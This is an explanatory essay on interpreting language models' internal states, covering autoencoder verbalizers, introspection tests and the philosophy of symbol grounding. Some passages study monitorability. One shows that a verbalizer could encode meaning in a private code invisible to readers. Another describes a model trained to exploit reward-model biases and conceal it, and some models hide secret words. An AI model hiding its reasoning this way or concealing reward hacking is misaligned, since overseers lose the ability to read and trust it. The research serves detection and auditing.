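The label can also depend on which texts are examined. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found neurons in BERT whose most activating sentences shared one theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have found a simple label and had no reason to doubt it. Examining more varied text effectively addresses this problem, but the label may then become too complicated to be of much use.

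A dictionary also depends on the random starting point of its training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting points, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the dictionary to be a list of the model's concepts, but it matters less if the features are a convenient way of dividing up the activations, much as two maps can divide a city into different districts.

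Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for features from trained transformers. Since even a random network preserves information about its input, a good score doesn't show that the model learned the feature or uses it.

Interventions can supply some of the missing evidence. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld use as their standard, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for the label than a list of passages, because a wrong label would probably have predicted the wrong answer. But the features came from a second network built to imitate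 the first, and analysing a single prompt took a lot of work.

A newer approach labels features without the passages. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the directions of sparse-autoencoder features to a verbalizer, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The verbalizer sometimes produced labels that matched both the feature's top passages and its existing label. They say they have no idea why this works. *SAE it out loud* translated 45 feature directions from a Qwen model into the activation space of a Gemma model and got plausible descriptions from Gemma's verbalizer too. Agreement between two methods makes a label more credible, unless both methods tend to produce the same obvious description.

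### A description that has to rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the verbalizers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which Anthropic published in May. Their method describes activations in English instead of using the dictionary. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the target, the model under study.

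The verbalizer is prompted for a description, with the target's activation inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this text. It has the target's layers up to the one that supplied the activation, plus a final learned step that converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

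If z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess, training reduces the average of

L = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to bring each guess closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better guesses more likely. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, explains that descriptions are judged indirectly because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no correct answer to check them against.

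The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / (the error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Training both models from scratch in this way was unstable. The verbalizer had not been trained on activations in place of words, so it produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on written summaries. They cut passages of text off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model reading each passage would be "thinking about" where it stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this initial training, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance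 in the activations, and the main training raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can suggest explanations that researchers would not have thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Russian kept appearing in the descriptions well before the reply, and even before the mention of vodka in the user's message. This led the team to look for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. The finding does not depend on the descriptions being accurate, because the team could read the faulty examples directly.

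### Why a private code would score just as well

The loss compares two lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, turns this into a proof. Let s be any rule that replaces each possible description with another, without giving two descriptions the same replacement. It might swap "rabbit" with "parliament" throughout. Suppose the verbalizer now writes s(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before it starts. Its guess is

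AR(s⁻¹(s(z))) = AR(z)

The guess and every score based on it stay the same, but a person reading the new description would think the model was considering a parliament. This is Putnam's permutation applied to descriptions instead of planets, and no reconstruction score can rule it out.

Training begins with a warm start in English rather than with an arbitrary code, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from the style it learned there. Both seem to matter, since some early runs without the warm start drifted into garbled text while their scores went up.

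Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for a hidden code in the descriptions. They paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. If the verbalizer had been passing information through its exact choice or order of words, the reconstructor should have done much worse on the rewritten versions. It did only slightly worse, and the gap did not widen during training.

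These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording but weaker evidence against one in the meaning, because translating a false statement into French doesn't change what it means. If the verbalizer always mentioned a parliament when the target was about to write "rabbit", and the reconstructor had learned this, a careful translation would preserve the code.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) warm-started an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on statements they had told Claude to make false but related to each passage. It explained almost as much of the variance as an autoencoder with a normal start (0.68 against 0.70), but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

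Part of the result can be explained without a code. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when told to lie, and the paragraph about the last word seems to provide most of the useful information. An autoencoder whose warm start used only that paragraph explained 0.67 of the variance. Training also removed text that didn't help. When Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, because it was the same for every activation and took up space without improving the score. A false claim can survive training if it varies with the activation.

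Denamganaï looked for private conventions between a verbalizer and the reconstructor trained with it by giving the verbalizer's descriptions to a reconstructor from a different autoencoder. For Qwen's descriptions, this second reconstructor did no worse than the original. For Gemma's, the original did better in some of the tests, so Gemma's descriptions may rely partly on a private convention.

### From a rabbit to a mouse

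If the verbalizer's words have the right connection with the target's states, editing those words should change what the target does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a rhyming couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model normally ended the second with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

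They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction for steering the model:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Adding enough of this direction at the line break eliminated "rabbit" from the rhymes and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat". Completely replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on the older Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

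The result shows that the description captured something that affects the rhyme, though it is less clear that this was a plan. Because the edit put the word "mouse" into the description, the direction might just have made mouse-related words more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions implied a reward for even numbers, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

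Šekrst and Geld accept that a description's words can change the reconstruction, but argue that the words are scored only on the reconstruction they produce. In their example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If a reconstructor recovers only what the two phrases have in common, they score equally well, even though only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A description can likewise identify an activation but be wrong about what it does. In the reward experiment, the internal state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and each would respond to the edit in the same way.

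Frege's distinction between sense and reference is useful here. The score can reward a description for picking out the right activation, but it doesn't depend on how the description presents that activation unless the wording changes the reconstruction. The steering experiments add evidence about effects, which the score doesn't provide, but the researchers chose which words to change and what would count as success.

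### False details in useful descriptions

Many claims in the descriptions are false. One description for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about particular people or things and 24% of its claims about details.

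Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model counted the claims that the original text contradicted or failed to support. Another test gave a model only the description and asked which of ten passages really came next:

| Target model | Correct continuation chosen | Claims contradicted or unsupported |
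|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can therefore be mostly wrong and still be enough to find the right text. The second column probably overstates somewhat how much is false, because a true remark about what the model expects next may have no support in the text so far. But much of the false content is made up. In one example, the text gave a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three different names, all wrong.

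In two studies, training did not remove these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved.

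Lek and colleagues identify one reason why the loss may fail to reward accurate information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. The two remaining directions, left and right, average to zero, so the best single guess is no better than it was without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward. Lek and colleagues instead give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the copy is equally consistent with right and up, "horizontal" shows that the activation points right. Training on this task kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

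A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a judge model do this for the last 50 steps of training, and claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because vague claims are harder to get wrong. The judge can only check claims about the text, so it doesn't directly correct false claims about what the model being described is doing with that text.

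Denamganaï tested whether a language model could use such descriptions to pick out the one true account of a conversation from nine. Each of the eight false accounts changed one or two claims in the true one. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the result with a description of some other conversation and 100% is perfect. With the right description, the language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The same descriptions were much better at showing which of several different conversations an activation came from. They can therefore help narrow down the topic, but they rarely distinguish between similar accounts, which is what most disputes about meaning require.

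### Whether a verbalizer adds anything to the text

In all these tests, a reader could have looked at the original text instead of using the verbalizer. A verbalizer is more valuable if it can report something about the target that the text doesn't reveal.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the model with no further training and prompts it with a question about the activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer, the model that describes the activations, to answer such questions. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the text and the question, without activations.

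To separate what the two models had learned, Li and colleagues trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The target learned these facts, but verbalizers that had not seen the biographies scored 0% on all six kinds of question. When the researchers instead trained the verbalizer, and not the target, on the biographies, it got between 12% and 50% right. Since the target had not learned the facts, the verbalizer had apparently recognised the names and answered from its own training.

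This is strong evidence that a correct answer may come from the verbalizer. The 0% is harder to interpret, because the target may be able to answer correctly even if its activations at those layers contain little of the relevant information for any verbalizer to extract. In a related test with at most ten possible answers to each question, a linear probe on the target's activations got only 18% to 38% right.

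Activation oracles extend LIT to more kinds of training question, such as which words came just before the activation. They let a researcher ask about a particular property, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps with reconstruction. But the question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Oracles did not solve the problem of close rivals either. In Denamganaï's test, a reader using an oracle's answers scored 19%.

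Natural language autoencoders did better in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. An automated auditor had to find the motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights already contained the secret, and Li and colleagues' worry applies here too. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find the secret somewhere in the model, but it does matter for any claim that a particular activation was about the secret. Descriptions of a later layer did not mention the scoring system, however, which suggests that the activations contributed something.

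In the most direct reply to Li and colleagues so far, a November 2026 study, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, the model did better when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore brought out information that the model could not report when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could often work out this information from the text alone, so the text contained it too. The warm start, which used another model's summaries, may also have taught the verbalizer to notice style and period better than Qwen normally does.

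In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to keep a secret word, then had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Subtraction is sensible because it should remove much of what both models get from the text.

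Verbalizers have more trouble explaining why a model gave an answer. Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions, then ran the model again without the hint to check whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could recover from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the verbalizers' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little from them about its influence. Bazzani and Mossing found that neither longer training nor a better design helped much with a similar task. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe result is evidence against that explanation, at least for the two models he tested.

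Bazzani and Mossing offer a second explanation, that the internal state contains the information but including it in the description does little to improve reconstruction. After the first 100 steps of training, their descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods the model used on mathematics problems, while reconstruction kept improving. If this explanation is right, the fact that a description omits some content is poor evidence that the state lacks it.

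### Asking the model itself

A researcher could also skip the verbalizer and ask the target about its own state. But the answer is hard to verify, because a model can produce fluent descriptions of its "thoughts" by imitating what people write about theirs.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can report its own internal states. He recorded the model's activations for a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a direction for that concept. He then added the direction to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought and named the concept. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought.

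Steering towards bread makes a model talk about bread whether or not it notices anything, so mentioning bread is not enough to show that the model detected a change. But the model had to say that it detected something before it named the concept, and the injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". This is decent evidence that the report depended on the changed state. The model succeeded 20% of the time, so it usually missed a state that the researcher knew was there, and its denials are weak evidence that a state is absent.

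Later in 2025, Ely Hahami and colleagues got the same 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. This ability collapsed when they asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list, or changed how they asked whether there had been an injection. Yet the model could classify the strength of an injection into four levels with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It seems to have had some access to how strongly its state had been disturbed, but less to which concept had been injected.

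In a similar test, Bazzani and Mossing injected 58 concepts into Qwen3-8B and had a verbalizer describe the resulting activations. The verbalizer named the concept more reliably from an activation at or soon after the injection layer than from the later layer it had been trained to read. A verbalizer that received many layers at once was more sensitive. Some failures to report a concept may therefore come from reading the wrong layer.

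These experiments have a known answer because the researchers made the direction themselves. They label it "bread" because they took it from the model's activations as the model read the word "bread". If the model then reports a thought about bread, its report matches the label, but both come from the same text. They would match equally well whether the direction represented the food, the word, or a conversation about baking.

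## Whether training on images, sound and action makes meanings observable

All the tests of Lindsey's "bread" direction used only text, which left several interpretations of it open. An obvious remedy is to train models on images, sounds and actions involving bread as well.

Training on images, sound and action might help in two ways that people often confuse. It might give a model's expressions more meaning, for example by connecting "bread" with actual loaves, and it might make that meaning easier for an observer to work out. The first could happen without the second. A girl whose grandmother has shown her which mushrooms are ceps has connected the word with real mushrooms, but a scientist with a scan of her brain may still be unable to tell which mushrooms she means.

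### A man in a room, and then in a robot

The best-known argument that processing symbols is not enough for understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him a story in Chinese and some questions about it, and he follows rules in English that tell him which shapes to hand back. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. If the story is about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, Searle could correctly answer that the man didn't eat it without knowing that the story is about food. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, since he runs the program and understands none of the Chinese.

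According to one objection, the robot reply, a computer would understand if it were inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He only has more symbols and rules. He adds that proponents of the robot reply concede part of his case, because they accept that understanding requires a causal connection with the world as well as a program.

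Searle's answer shows that a camera would not help the man understand Chinese, but it is less convincing about the robot as a whole. When critics said that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man didn't, Searle had the man memorise the rules, so that no part of the system was outside him. He can't make the same move with the robot, because the man can't memorise a camera or the things in front of it.

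The man in the robot is in much the same position as a researcher who has a model's activations but doesn't know where they came from. The researcher would make real progress by tracing the wiring and finding that certain activations come from a camera pointed at a loaf, but could not have learned this from the activations alone.

Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should change our minds if we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. For him, then, looking inside a machine could count against its having meanings, however good its cameras were.

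### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them, and not just for the people who interpret it. Suppose you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of shapes you looked up would be defined by more strings of shapes. Harnad thinks this would be hard but possible for someone who already speaks another language, since people have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of their knowledge of the world. He thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language.

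In his solution, a system first forms iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that things cast on its sensors, such as the shapes horses cast on a retina. These let it judge how alike two views are, but not pick out horses, because views of different things blend into one another. Picking out horses requires categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from named examples.

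The system can then combine these names to define new ones. If "horse" and "stripes" are connected to the senses in this way, it can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes" together, and could recognise its first zebra from that definition.

This is a plausible account of how a few words tied to things could support many others. But Harnad says that an icon no more means a horse than a camera's image does, so a researcher who finds one inside a network still has to interpret it. The categorical representation is also hard to interpret, because it only needs to separate horses from the alternatives the system has encountered. If a network has been trained on images of horses, cows and dogs but not mules, its success at naming horses does not show whether the state behind "horse" represents only horses or both horses and mules.

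### Five relations that people call grounding

Language models compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of applying explicit rules to symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore restate Harnad's question. They ask how these vectors could be about things in the world, and not merely related to other vectors, without relying on human interpreters. They think the debate has confused five relations:

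| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of the word, through conversation |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. If a word's representation is linked to a mental image of a dog, we still need to know what makes the image about a dog. They make the same objection to Harnad's solution. Harnad could reply that horses cause the icons of horses, so the link between them needs no interpreter. But then the causal link grounds the icons, and causal links can also run through text.

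Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer to things without sensory input, because a model trained only on text can meet both conditions of their teleological theory, a causal link and a history of selection. The text supplies the link, and developers can supply the selection by training the model further to give answers that people prefer, with factual accuracy as one of the standards. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about uranium, it has the function of tracking uranium.

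This argument has a gap because people can only reward answers that seem accurate to them. Training might therefore select a state for tracking what raters believe about uranium rather than uranium itself. When the raters are right, both descriptions fit the same training history. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that only referential grounding is relevant but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

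Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that sensory input and a body are not sufficient. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, and a separate controller moves a robot to carry them out. Nobody adjusts the language model according to whether the robot succeeds. Connecting the model to the robot therefore doesn't change the history of the model's states, so on this theory the body adds nothing to what those states refer to.

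If they are right, sensory training can add meaning that no one could see in the activations. The states of two identical networks could refer to different things because the networks were trained differently, as with the two hospital models, and an observer would need the training records to find this out.

### What a camera delivers

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each point, and a sound recording is a list of air pressure measurements, so a network that receives them is receiving more numbers. In a 2026 post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model given pixels may represent only "patterns in pixel space" unless it has the right learning history. Sahlgren and Carlsson likewise regard what such models learn as structural knowledge that covers several kinds of input. They are willing to call it visual understanding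 but hesitate to call it referential.

Suppose a state becomes active whenever a model receives a picture of a rabbit. It could stand for rabbits, for rabbit-shaped patches in an image, or for the word "rabbit", which tends to accompany such pictures. Quine's alternative readings of "gavagai" also remain possible, because every photograph of a rabbit shows undetached rabbit parts.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, shows how training on pictures leaves these readings open. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector u and one that turns a caption into a vector v. Training takes a batch of images with their captions and asks which caption belongs to which image. The probability it gives to caption j for image i is

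p(j | i) = exp(s uᵢ·vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s uᵢ·vₖ)

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and s is a learned scale. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of the right caption for each image, and of the right image for each caption.

In a batch with a photograph of a rabbit, a photograph of a door, and their captions, the rabbit photograph might score 3 with "a rabbit" and 1 with "a door". The right caption then gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. Training will push this towards 100%, but the network could achieve that by detecting fur, long ears, or the grass behind the rabbit. The mule problem arises again here because the formula compares only captions in the same batch. Training therefore pushes the network to tell rabbits from hares or toy rabbits only if those also appear in its batches with different captions.

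If we rotate all the image and caption vectors in the same way, every score in the formula stays the same, so the training objective doesn't determine what any one number in a vector stands for. It does determine which pictures go with which words, so an observer who can look at the pictures can quickly tell if a network's state for "rabbit" responds to something other than rabbits.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer to anything in the world, because its training rewards only correct matches between images and captions. That seems a little strict, given what they say about text. They suggest that training a model to predict text can favour states that track the situation the text describes, at least in limited domains such as board games, because tracking it is more efficient than memorising sentences. Tracking rabbits might similarly be an efficient way to match thousands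 of different rabbit photographs with their captions.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined individual neurons in CLIP's image network. One responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to an image of the written word "spider". These pictures have very few pixels in common, so the neuron can't just be detecting a spider-shaped patch, and it might be said to represent an idea.

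Responding to written words also led CLIP to misclassify an object. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with several possible captions. When Goh and colleagues showed it a Granny Smith apple, it gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6%. After they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on the apple, it gave "iPod" 99.7%.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the state represents. If it represents iPods, CLIP has misrepresented an apple. But CLIP learned to match images with captions, and people who post a picture with "iPod" written in it probably do mention iPods. If the state represents what a caption is likely to mention, it may be correct. The spider neuron raises the "water or gin" problem again, even though CLIP was trained on millions of pictures, because the neuron could represent one idea or "spiders, Spider-Man or the word 'spider'".

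Experiments can help rule out some of these rival interpretations. In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) found that they could isolate or remove the part of CLIP's representation that deals with spelling, and so separate the model's ability to read from its ability to recognise natural images. If a state still responds to rabbits after that part is removed, it is much more likely to mean "rabbit" than "the word 'rabbit'". It could still mean "what a caption would mention", because captions also mention rabbits in images that contain no writing.

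### Models that join words to pictures and movements

Many later vision-language models join a vision network to an existing language model. Flamingo's developers, for example, kept the language model's weights fixed and trained new parts to pass it information from images. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as sensorimotor grounding, but think it doesn't let the language model refer to anything it couldn't already refer to.

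Such a connection may also be incomplete. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* borrows its methods from research on embodied simulation, the theory that people partly reactivate sensory experience when they understand a sentence. Someone who reads about an egg in a frying pan may respond faster to a picture of a broken egg than a whole one. The first of the paper's four studies tested whether models that combine words with pictures or sounds also detect features that a sentence implies but doesn't state. The models were sensitive to colour and shape, but not to size, orientation or loudness. An observer therefore can't assume that a model trained on pictures has connected a word with everything the pictures show.

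Models that control robots have a closer connection to the world. RT-2 started as a vision-language model, and its developers trained it further to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, also learn from records of the robot's position and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this training can give internal states new functions, because it keeps the states that help the robot act successfully.

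Action also gives observers better tests. Suppose we ask a robot to fetch the rabbit from a table that holds a live rabbit, a cardboard cut-out of one and a card with "rabbit" written on it. If the robot repeatedly picks the live rabbit, we can set aside the interpretations on which "rabbit" means a rabbit-shaped patch or the word itself. Nobody could run this test on a model that only produces text. The test can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, however, since the robot can't pick up one without the other.

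Training on action could also make a model's contents harder to describe in our vocabulary. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' contents may be partly "alien", because a model might track whatever matters for prediction or control without dividing up the world as people do. A robot with a simple gripper might have a state for soft things of a certain width, including rabbits and slippers. An observer might work out exactly when this state occurs and still have no English word for it.

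### What the senses add to knowledge

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on about 4,442 words, using two existing collections of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant or familiar they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word names through each sense and through actions with different parts of the body.

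The models resembled people most on non-sensory qualities, less on sensory ones, and hardly at all on those related to movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual qualities. This fits the idea that text leaves out part of what people know about flowers or footballs, and that images restore some of it. However, models with and without visual training may also differ in size and in the text they learned from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images. The method may also make models look more like people than they are, because models can do better when asked to rate a sensory quality than when they produce associations freely.

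The result is of limited use to the observer because a rating is an output, and two systems can agree that roses have a strong smell without having similar internal states. But if the ratings differ, that is a good reason not to assume that a model's state for "rose" has everything that the word calls to mind in a person.

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024) shows how much a network can learn from a modest amount of sensory data. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network much like CLIP on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that a child wore on his head from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings supplied about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances. The network received the utterances as written transcripts, not as sound.

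The researchers then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the child's surroundings. Across 22 words, it chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could also match some words with pictures of objects that looked different from the ones in the recordings. The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or of what speakers intend, so these results weaken the view that children need such knowledge to learn their first words. But the network could also choose a ball over a cat, a car and a chair by treating "ball" as "round patch", or as "thing on the playroom floor" if that is where the balls usually were.

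People born blind offer a comparison, because they learn colour words without seeing colours. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35. The participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour.

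Colour was also the quality that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people had worked out much of what they knew from other facts, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Those facts help with the texture of a bear's skin but are less useful for its colour.

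Judy Kim and colleagues then studied what blind people understand about colour in general, in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants had learned how colour works without learning the colour of every kind of object.

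People still take "yellow" to refer to yellow when a blind person says it. Sight seems to affect what people know about colours, and perhaps the sense colour words have for them, much more than what the words refer to. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that reference doesn't require the relevant sensory input. The support is only partial for a text model, because blind people touch, hear and move among the things they talk about.

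### How many readings survive

People who think internal states can reveal meaning can reasonably reply that sensory data rules out many rival readings, even if no amount of it rules out all of them. Suppose a state responds to live rabbits, and to photographs and drawings of them from every angle, but not to hares or the written word "rabbit", and it guides a robot's hand to the rabbit. Very few of the remaining readings would make any practical difference. Harnad goes further and thinks that if a system can identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to, its abilities "fix" what the symbols mean, although even this would not guarantee that it has subjective meaning.

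For words like "rabbit", this reply seems largely right. Each new kind of input rules out some readings, and those that no input rules out, such as "undetached rabbit parts", also remain when we interpret each other. If Lewis was right about naturalness, we have a reason to reject those too. It would be unreasonable to demand that sensory data rule out every conceivable alternative, since we don't demand that of other evidence.

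The reply is weaker for other words. Cameras on Earth and Twin Earth would record the same rivers, so they would not show whether "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ. There is no specific thing to photograph for "democracy" or "unless". Images from training also don't reveal what someone means today. The vision-language models in Cheng and Cotterell's tests did no better than text models at recovering pronouns and colours, because they received only the words during the test. By contrast, Sahlgren and Carlsson's robot doorman can interpret "door!" because it sees the boxes when the person shouts.

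Even for "rabbit", the reply works only if the observer can see the rabbit as well as the activations. If we had only the activations of a robot in an unknown place, without its camera footage or a record of its arm movements, we could no more tell what they meant than Searle, inside his robot, could tell what his symbols meant.

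## Whether people's meanings can be observed

People routinely work out what others mean without looking inside their heads. When the woman with the boxes shouts "Door!", we could try to improve on the bystander's guess by examining her brain, asking her, or studying how the people around her use the word.

### Finding a text that fits a scan

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which three people each listened to 16 hours of stories while being scanned with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. These changes follow nerve activity over about ten seconds, and people speak more than two words a second, so one image can reflect more than twenty words, and the words could not be read off one at a time.

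Tang and colleagues therefore worked from text to brain. They ran the stories through an early version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, and recorded its activations. For each person, they fitted a second model that predicts the response at each point in the brain from those activations. To decode a new story, the language model proposes several ways of continuing the text so far. The fitted model predicts the brain's response to each, and the software keeps the continuations that best match the scan. This follows Bayes' rule:

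P(text | scan) ∝ P(text) × P(scan | text)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The language model takes care of the first factor by proposing only plausible English, and the fitted model supplies the second.

Suppose the text so far is "I was crying and I had no", and two points in the brain responded with strengths of 1.0 and 0.2. If the fitted model predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for "wallet" but 0.3 and 0.6 for "shoes", the squared differences add up to 0.02 for "wallet" and 0.65 for "shoes", so "wallet" is the better match. But if the predicted response for "purse" is almost the same as for "wallet", the scan cannot distinguish them. In one of the stories, the narrator is crying and has no wallet, but in the text decoded from one listener, she is crying without her purse.

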